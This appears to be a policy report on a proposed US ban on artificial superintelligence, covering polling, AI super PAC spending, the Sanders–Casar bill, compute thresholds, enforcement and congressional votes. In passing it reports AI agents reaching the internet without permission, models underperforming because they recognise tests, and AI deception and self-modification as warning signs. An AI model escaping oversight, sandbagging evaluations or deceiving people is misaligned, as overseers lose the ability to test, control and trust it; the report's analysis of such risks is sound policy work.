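Miotti and colleagues also argue that their campaign needs less money than one on an ordinary political issue. They estimate that the two sides of the abortion debate spent around $400 million in 2024, each working to cancel out the other. They expect much less opposition to their own campaign because hardly anyone wants to risk extinction. They would be right if everyone agreed that superintelligence might kill them, but many people in the industry don't, and their political committees had raised tens of millions of dollars before any ban was under consideration.

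### Do voters want a ban?

In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek describes, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish "safety guardrails for AI systems", and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Almost nobody is against guardrails, however, and the word could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to a licensing system. Support for regulation can also be lukewarm. When Fox News asked voters in April 2023 how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI, 35% said "very" and 41% said "somewhat". An advocate could truthfully tell a senator that three-quarters of voters thought it was important, but fewer than half of them said "very".

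Pollsters have asked about a ban much less often. In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation.

The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would be satisfied by good enough safety tests. Someone in the second group might prefer a licensing law to the Sanders–Casar bill. The question also doesn't mention China, lost jobs or lost medical discoveries, which opponents would certainly raise. The result is still good evidence that a member who supported strict limits wouldn't be far from public opinion.

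Even popular policies don't decide many votes. Hashim judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't decide people's votes in November, except in some local races and ballot measures. The figure in the title of EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) suggests that AI was on many voters' minds, but people can cite AI as a concern and still vote for the party they always support.

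Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But voters can oppose a data center because of their electricity bills, without having any opinion on superintelligence.

Candidates chose their themes accordingly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cited estimates of about $60 million in spending. Tech Oversight found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new advertisements linked big technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though a few warned about the dangers of AI.

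Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to think the message won them the election. The advertisements can't prove that, but they do show which messages campaign professionals expected to work, since campaigns normally test a message before spending much on it. Few campaigns chose extinction as their message.

### Who spent what in the midterms?

Most of the AI money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. There were two main networks.

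Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. It has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

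Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, its largest known donor, had given $20 million of that. The group has ties to three super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. It supports transparency and oversight, and a member who wins with its help has no particular reason to vote for a ban on what Anthropic is building.

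AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports. By late June, groups favoring regulation had outspent groups favoring the industry on the elections, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

These totals leave out state elections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend another $65 million on state candidates who favor AI, and that Meta and Google had set up a $10 million committee in California.

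The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future had defeated its main target, and state legislators elsewhere may now hesitate to write AI bills. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little in policy. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the spending had at least made AI a more prominent issue. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost, so evidently neither side's spending decided the race.

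The table shows some of the other races. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
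| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: about $2.1 million for the Republicans | All four lost |

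White gives the lower figure for South Carolina and Stan the higher. South Carolina was Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. The winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had mocked Graham as "Data Center Darline".

### Did the money work?

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by the Leading the Future network had won their primaries, and one had lost. The Public First network had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's race, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

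A committee can easily achieve win rates like these by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, was on the winning side in all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Supporting a safe candidate doesn't change who sits in Congress, though the committee may still benefit if the winner is grateful.

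AI groups also mostly avoided close contests in the fall. An analysis by The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Focusing on primaries makes some sense, since fewer people vote in them and many districts are safe for one party. But it leaves only a few November races for judging whether the money mattered.

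Those races can't settle the question, because Democrats won almost every competitive seat and any group that supported Republicans was likely to do badly. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Graham might well have lost even without any advertisements about data centers, and Evans even without Public First's $600,000.

Members' fear of campaign money may matter more than its effect on voters. Fairshake took credit in 2024 when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, lost his seat. The following year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Members could fear being next without proof that Fairshake had beaten Brown. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

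Hashim thinks something similar has happened with AI. In his view, the industry's committees did poorly and the safety side's did well, so members will be less afraid of supporting strong laws. This is plausible even if the committees changed very few votes, because members go by what other politicians believe about an election. But he probably overstates the safety groups' success. The candidate they spent the most on lost, and they backed candidates on both sides of the Democratic wave.

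Some people doubt that Congress can act against its donors. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, told Dario Amodei, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". Amodei's company, Anthropic, had helped fund the side asking for more regulation, but Massie was complaining that technology executives pay for politicians and then write their own rules. A ban on superintelligence would be a good test of this, since neither of the two big campaign-funding networks is asking for one.

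Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but a member facing a primary in 2028 can't assume the donors agree.

### Lobbying between elections

Companies have a much bigger advantage in everyday lobbying than they had in the midterms. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying, Anthropic $720,000, and Meta more than $24 million. Meta's total covered AI and many other issues, including children's safety and taxes.

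The groups that warn about superintelligence have a few lobbyists each, while Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people lobbying on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate interests.

That comparison exaggerates the opposition to a ban. Public Citizen's total includes anyone who lobbied on any AI issue, such as a hospital asking about medical software or a film studio worried about copyright. Anthropic lobbies for some safety rules and wants others weakened, so its spending doesn't belong entirely to either side. Disclosure forms also list the issues without showing which took most of the lobbyists' time.

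The safety side has come much closer to matching the industry in elections than in lobbying, which may be the wrong priority for people who want a particular law. A super PAC can help elect a sympathetic member, but it takes a lobbyist who knows the bill to persuade a committee's lawyers to keep a strict definition of superintelligence when a company has offered them a looser one.

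## What would a law against superintelligence have to say?

A ban on superintelligence has to define something nobody has built, clearly enough that an engineer can tell whether a planned project is legal. Sanders and Casar tried to do this with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on September 23, 2026. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Defining superintelligence seems to be hard, since the sponsors changed their definition within three weeks of announcing the bill.

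### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Sanders bill would outlaw building or deploying artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

The plan announced on September 3 was stricter. Sanders and Casar wanted to cover systems that matched people across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have outlawed the possible AGI that OpenAI released the same day. The later wording covers only models that do better than people at most tasks.

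The rest of the bill, as Stan, Roll Call and the sponsors' summary describe it, works like this:

- Companies would immediately have to pause development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train.
- A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of experts to advise it, would write safety rules. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
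- Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to file a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.
- The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

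The bill also deals with precursor capabilities, which are abilities that suggest superintelligence is near. Its examples include an AI deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with these abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill bans such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A literal ban on AI that can deceive people would cover chatbots on sale today, since they sometimes mislead their users, yet Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Under a ban, someone would have to decide how much deception to allow.

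The sponsors present the pause as a way to make companies keep their promises. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta and OpenAI, which said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely. It also quotes Anthropic, which made a similar commitment in 2023. But those promises applied only once a company had found a danger it couldn't manage, while the bill would stop every large project before anyone had found such a danger.

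The condition for ending the pause is also loose. Few agencies are fully staffed, so a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty. A president who liked AI could quickly fill the department with people who would write weak rules. A fixed review date, with a vote in Congress on extending the pause, would be harder to abuse.

When the sponsors unveiled the bill, Roll Call described it as "as-yet unnumbered" and mentioned no cosponsors. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its supporters include AI company employees such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an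 existential catastrophe for humanity". Reintroducing the bill in the new Congress will give the sponsors a chance to tighten its definitions.

### Outcome, capability or computing power

A law can define the forbidden system by outcome, by capability or by input. An outcome test covers a system that, taken as a whole, exceeds humans or could end humanity. A capability test covers a system with one particular ability, such as improving itself. An input test depends on what went into the system, usually computing power, regardless of what the system can do. The Sanders–Casar bill uses an outcome test for its ban, a capability test for precursors, and a computing power test for its pause.

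| Test | How officials measure it | When it takes effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Compare the system with people on many tasks | After someone has built it | Officials may confirm the danger too late |
| Capability | Test the model for a specific ability | When the ability shows up in a test | Testers miss the ability, or developers stop just short of the limit |
| Input | Count the operations used in training | Before training starts | Better algorithms do more with the same computing power |

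The phrase "beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks" is open to legal dispute because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a leading expert, or who draws up the list of tasks. A company could divide the work its model does badly into hundreds of separate tasks and group the work it does well into a few, so that the model beats humans at fewer than half the tasks on the list.

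Senators Hawley and Blumenthal tried to be more specific in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. A harmless system is less likely to meet all three conditions, but officials would have to prove all three. The stakes were lower because the bill would set up a testing program rather than ban superintelligence.

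Capability tests are more concrete, but they go out of date. PauseAI has proposed banning the training of any model that its developer expects to score more than 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about that in 2023, and many ordinary models now score higher without having taken control from people. A model can also score below its real ability because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it had learned to recognize tests. A bad score is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a good score is that it has one.

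Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. A company has to plan and pay for a big training run months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before training begins. The European Union uses the same figure as the bill, 10^25 operations, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. The law would still need rules for counting operations. A company might train one model with 9 × 10^24 operations, use it to generate training data for a second, and argue that the first model's operations shouldn't count toward the second model's total.

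In March, Sanders also proposed a blunter limit on inputs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would restrict data centers instead of models. Officials can easily see whether someone is building a data center, but they can't tell from the outside whether it will train a superintelligence or stream films.

LawAI, a legal think tank, thinks computing power works best as a first filter for deciding which models deserve attention, followed by capability tests. It also recommends giving a named body the authority and expertise to update the threshold. If Congress instead fixed the threshold at 10^25 operations in the statute, it would have to pass another law each time the number went out of date.

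### One training run

Suppose a company plans a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth below the bill's limit. It rents 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run takes 46 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the run costs about $14 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

After the main run, the company trains the model for two more days on coding and research. This adds about 5% to the total.

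Suppose also that the law has a capability test and an outcome test. A model fails the capability test if, without human help, it improves its own training program enough to cut the computing power needed by more than 25%. It fails the outcome test if officials find that it beats typical professionals on more than 50 of 100 tasks. The scores in the table are invented.

| Stage | Operations (limit 10^25) | Improvement to its own training (limit 25%) | Tasks won (limit 50) |
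|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | no model to test | no model to test |
| Day 30 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 15% | 35 |
| Day 46 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 27% | 46 |
| Day 49 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 34% | 58 |

The model never reaches the computing limit, so the pause wouldn't have applied to it. It fails the capability test by day 46, and a law requiring tests every ten days would have given officials some warning. It fails the outcome test only on day 49, when the company has already built what the law forbids.

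The outcome test also depends heavily on which humans the model is compared with. The day 49 model might win 80 of the 100 tasks against average adults but only 30 against leading experts, which would make it illegal under only the first reading. The "easily modified" wording in the sponsors' September 3 summary would help with the day 46 model, since two days of extra practice is surely an easy modification. But officials would have to predict the effect of that practice.

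Officials could have stopped the run before it began if the computing limit had been lower. MIRI's limit of 10^24, for instance, is an eighth of what the company planned to use. Only an input test can reliably stop a run in advance, because there is no model to test until training is under way.

However, a limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much computing power to get the same result a year later. Leahy and Alfour cite the cost of training a GPT-2 equivalent, which fell by a factor of only 2.5 a year over about seven years, partly because chips got cheaper. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the sixfold figure may be the better guide to frontier systems.

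The next table shows how many operations it would take with 2026 methods to match what a run of 10^25 operations could achieve in later years.

| Years after 2026 | If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

At the sixfold rate, a model trained just under the limit in 2029 would be as capable as one trained with more than 200 times as many operations in 2026. To keep the limit equally strict, officials would have to cut it to about 5 × 10^22 operations, which a thousand H100s could do in a day and a half. Policing every run of that size would be very hard.

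These figures could be too pessimistic. A pause would probably slow the growth in efficiency, because researchers learn a lot from large experiments, and some improvements might not work at all in small models. But companies could keep experimenting below the limit, and a law that made computing power scarce would give them a strong reason to use it more efficiently.

A law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power could miss some that advance the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' computing power have typically been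 too high, so officials would need the companies' own records.

### A lawyer's case against banning an outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, objects to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a law couldn't be enforced until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

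Hernández would ban the steps that lead to the harm, as some laws already do. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if no one has stolen any data, and American export law punishes a firm for shipping restricted software without a license, whatever it intended. Possible triggers for an AI law include a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. Hernández offers these only as illustrations, and each would need a test and a numerical threshold before a company could know whether it was breaking the law.

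The argument also draws on how companies treat vague rules. Multinationals avoid as much tax as they can without committing evasion, keep audited books to prove it, and might escape 80% of what a law was meant to achieve. Falling 80% short is tolerable for a tax law but not for a law against superintelligence. Hernández expects an AI ban to copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI but enforces this mostly with fines and doesn't stop a company from building such systems in private.

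The Sanders–Casar bill avoids the worst of these problems. It covers development as well as deployment, and violators could go to prison. Its second definition covers a system that *could* destroy or disempower humanity, so officials could act before the system tried. But they can't test that ability directly, and would have to infer it from abilities such as breaking into computer networks or making long-term plans. In practice, they would use the kind of precursor tests that Hernández recommends, but without Congress having chosen which ones.

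Hernández's model is nuclear arms control, which relies on definite quantities: no nuclear test of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. These are less like bans than Hernández suggests. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to judge how much missing material to worry about, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports. The treaty against all nuclear tests hasn't come into force. The numbers still help inspectors know what to look for, but nobody knows how much computing power or self-improvement makes a superintelligence, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb.

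Some people think the law can manage without exact lines. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the writer TsviBT wonders whether it matters that AGI is hard to define, since courts work with fuzzy terms all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued, much like TsviBT, that many laws cover categories whose boundaries take an expert to interpret, and that proof that a system is superintelligent may arrive too late.

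One of Hernández's readers, who works in Tokyo, thinks vague rules can be stricter than clear ones. Japan's tax authority often punishes companies for breaking the spirit of the law even when they have followed its text, so companies avoid borderline practices. The reader admits that officials with this much discretion could become corrupt or unpredictable, but thinks Japan avoids this through professional staff and published guidance. This is a good argument for giving the AI department some discretion, but it is less persuasive for a new American agency whose leaders would change with the president. Hernández also worries that companies would move their riskiest projects abroad.

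Another reader points out that a precise definition can still be a bad one. The federal ban on assault weapons, which ran from 1994 to 2004, listed particular guns and features, but many of those features affected how a rifle looked more than how deadly it was. A third reader would start with an obviously overbroad definition and narrow it as researchers learn more, because the industry may be much harder to regulate by the time a perfect definition exists. I expect this approach to appeal most to people who think superintelligence is near, since they have the most to lose by waiting.

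Hernández also wants strict liability, which means punishing a violation whether or not the company was careless or knew about it. American courts are reluctant to combine strict liability with long prison terms. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict a man of a crime carrying up to ten years in prison, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire like a machine gun. Prosecutors under the Sanders–Casar bill might have to prove an engineer knew that a model beat people at most tasks. It would be much easier to prove that the engineer had knowingly started a run of 10^25 operations without permission.

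A sensible bill would therefore use the clear limits for companies' everyday rules, such as when to file a plan or stop for a test. It could also give the department discretion to halt a project that stays within the limits but still looks dangerous, and let the company appeal quickly to a court. Congress could reserve prison for people who hide a project or ignore an order to stop, since a jury can understand both offenses.

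### What enforcement would take

Officials would need reports from the companies, inspectors in data centers, a register of chips, legal protection for informants, and staff who understood the results.

The law has to require reporting below the level at which the pause applies. The company in the example planned 8 × 10^24 operations, so if only "advanced" projects had to file plans, the department would never have heard of it. A reporting threshold of 10^24 would have covered it. Companies would also have to report test results and accidents as they happened, not only in a plan filed at the start.

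The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over information about a system before deploying it, including its code and weights if officials asked, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a foundation for later regulation, with only small reservations. But the minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, and a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars might pay that to stay ahead of its rivals.

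Companies can only report escapes they know about, so a law that requires reporting would also have to require continuous monitoring and say how long companies must keep the records. Sanders' office says OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gotten onto the internet without permission in July. A 24-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because the 24 hours would have started only when the company discovered the escape.

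Inspectors would use those records to check a company's account of a run, comparing the chips' activity logs with the plan the company had filed. They couldn't do this from outside the building, because the 5,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 7 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centers use, and their electricity use wouldn't show whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions. A company could also split a run between several cloud providers, so the providers would have to report large customers and the department would have to add up the totals.

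Inspectors could use a chip register to find the sites they need to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for strict limits on owning more than eight top-end chips. That is far stricter than the Sanders–Casar limit requires, since eight H100s would need about a century to do 10^25 operations, and a thousand would need nine or ten months. Congress could therefore start by requiring registration only for clusters of a thousand chips or more, which would exempt nearly all universities and small firms, and lower the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

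Employees may notice things that no inspector would, such as a manager leaving out a bad test result or a team training a model under another project's name. Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind already support the bill publicly, but revealing an employer's secrets is much riskier. The law should protect anyone who reports a reasonable suspicion to the department, even if they turn out to be wrong, because capability tests will often be ambiguous. It should also override any contract that forbids employees to talk to officials.

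Good staff may be the hardest thing to get. Hawley and Blumenthal would use the Energy Department, which already has nuclear laboratories, supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. An older Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have used the Commerce Department. Sanders and Casar would create a new department. That could give AI more attention at cabinet level but would take longer, and the pause would continue in the meantime.

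The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Under an early draft of the Center for AI Policy's model bill, senior officials at the agency regulating those companies couldn't own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, and they couldn't lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the draft in *RTFB*. He worried about officials moving back and forth between the agency and the industry, but he also thought the rules might be too harsh. Three years is a very long time in AI, so a candidate who met the rule might never have worked on anything like the models they were supposed to judge.

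Government could instead rely on outside auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which the Commerce Department's AI testing center would license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one to judge whether they were doing enough about catastrophic risks, but the bill didn't give anyone the power to make a company follow the auditor's advice. Auditors can save a department a lot of work, but under a ban the department would still have to order companies to stop.

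Destroying a superintelligence would be harder than finding it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector could watch a company erase its copy and still not know whether an employee or a foreign spy had made another. Officials can stop a training run but may not be able to recall the model it produces. This is the best practical reason to act on computing power and early capabilities, even though both are imperfect measures of the danger.

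### Why some safety groups held back

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asked for a more measured approach, but in the statement Roll Call quoted, he didn't say which parts of the bill went too far. His group wants an enforceable deal with China, so he may object mainly to the United States stopping first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement.

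The pause is harder to support than the ban. A group can want to outlaw superintelligence but see no reason to stop every model above 10^25 operations, many of which would be useful and fairly safe. Hernández thinks governments will reject any ban that doesn't leave room for beneficial progress. Leahy and Alfour would delay limits on chips and precursor models until other countries join, so they could welcome the ban but doubt the pause.

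MIRI's researchers might instead find the bill too weak, since its limit is ten times as high as theirs and the pause could end within a year or two. Lowering the limit to satisfy MIRI would make the bill harder for the Alliance to support. Sanders and Casar could gain more allies by separating the ban from the pause, so that a senator who wanted only one could vote for it.

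## Where do AI bills stop on the way to becoming law?

Most bills never come to a vote. Members of the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, about 1.7%, became law. That figure slightly understates a bill's chances, because leaders often fold the text of one bill into another and sponsors introduce many bills just to make a point. An AI bill with serious sponsors has better odds, but it still has to get past the same people who stop other bills.

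### From introduction to signature

Any member can introduce a bill. After that, somebody has to agree to move it at nearly every step.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The chamber's parliamentarian matches the bill to one or more committees | Nobody, though the choice of committee may decide the bill's fate |
| Hearing | The committee questions witnesses | The chair, who sets the schedule |
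| Committee vote | Members amend the bill in a session called a markup, then vote on sending it to the full chamber | The chair, or a majority of the committee |
| Floor time | Leaders schedule a debate and a vote | The Speaker in the House, the majority leader in the Senate |
| Cloture | The Senate votes to end debate | Any 41 senators |
| Agreement between chambers | The House and Senate pass the same text | Either chamber |
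| Signature or veto | The president signs the bill or rejects it | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override |

A chair can kill a bill by doing nothing, and so can a Speaker or majority leader. Neither has to give a reason.

House members can get around both with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. Representative Thomas Massie used one in November 2025 to bring up a bill to release the government's files about Jeffrey Epstein, which the Speaker had resisted. The bill passed 427 to 1. But petitions rarely succeed, because members of the majority have to defy their own leaders in public.

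Senate floor time is often as scarce as votes. If a single senator objects to moving quickly, the majority leader usually has to win cloture twice, once to start debate on the bill and once to end it. Each attempt involves a day's wait and up to 30 hours of further debate, so one contested bill can take a week or more. A majority leader who also has judges to confirm and a budget to pass won't spend that week on a bill that seems likely to fail.

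A budget procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass some bills with a simple majority, but only if they mainly change spending, taxes or debt. A tax on computing power might qualify, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly wouldn't.

### The votes in 2027

Democrats will have 56 senators and probably 259 representatives. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

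| Vote | Needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

At least four Republican senators have shown an interest in AI legislation. Josh Hawley has a testing bill with Richard Blumenthal. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill in September to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. John Thune of South Dakota and Ted Cruz of Texas were working on a lighter bill. A modest testing law might therefore get 60 votes, but none of the four has endorsed a ban.

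A ban would probably lose some Democrats too. Several of the new senators, such as James Talarico of Texas and Adam Hamilton of Kansas, are moderates from states that usually vote Republican. If ten Democrats voted against cloture, the bill would need 14 Republican votes instead of four. In the House, though, supporters could lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill without any Republican votes.

The veto is a much bigger obstacle than the filibuster. To override one, supporters would need at least 11 of the Senate's 44 Republicans and 31 of the 176 in the House. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started with seven Republicans. Even if all seven return in January and vote to override, supporters would need 24 more House Republicans.

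Democrats could abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills with 51 votes. They would then no longer need four Republicans to pass an AI bill, but they would still need 11 to override a veto, so the change would help little while Donald Trump opposes the bill.

Congress overrode a Trump veto once in his first term. He vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him. Many Republicans voted against him because they had already supported the bill, and because Congress had passed a defense bill every year for six decades, a history that a new law on superintelligence would lack.

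The majority leader decides whether any of these Senate votes happen. On December 1, Democrats again chose Chuck Schumer for the job, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin, who have both called for a pause on advanced AI, had said they would vote for Van Hollen (MPR News, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*). Schumer may not hold this against them.

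### Which committee would get the bill?

Congress has no standing committee on AI, so several committees can claim jurisdiction over an AI bill. The party that controls a chamber usually makes its top member on each committee the chair. The last column shows the top Democrat on each committee in the outgoing Congress.

| Committee | Its claim on a superintelligence bill | Top Democrat in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
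| Senate Commerce | Technology, consumer safety and technical standards | Maria Cantwell |
| Senate Judiciary | New crimes and prison terms | Richard Durbin, who is retiring |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | New departments and cybersecurity | Gary Peters, who is retiring |
| Senate Banking | Export controls | Elizabeth Warren |
| House Energy and Commerce | Regulation of business | Frank Pallone |
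| House Science | Federal research and technical standards | Zoe Lofgren |
| House Judiciary | New crimes and prison terms | Jamie Raskin |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export controls and international agreements | Gregory Meeks |

The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee with the strongest claim to jurisdiction, but the House can send it to several, and each can hold it up. The Sanders–Casar bill covers so many subjects that all four House committees in the table could claim jurisdiction over it. A bill that only required developers to report large training runs might go to one or two.

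Sponsors draft bills with committee referral in mind. The commerce committees have a strong claim to a bill that gives a job to the Commerce Department, but other committees take over if the bill gives the same job to the Department of Homeland Security. Advocates should therefore know which committee chair is likely to receive a bill before they ask anyone to cosponsor it.

Cantwell is probably the most important chair for advocates to persuade. She represents Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, and in 2026 she argued for strict federal standards and independent testing. She is friendlier to regulation than Cruz, who chairs the committee now, but she might not support a ban.

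### September 2026

In September 2026 Congress was under about as much pressure to pass an AI law as it is likely to face without a disaster. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, then said the industry should slow down. IAPP reports that OpenAI had also emailed congressional offices on September 9, urging them to pass safety legislation. Companies normally lobby against new rules, so it was unusual for some of the largest to ask for them.

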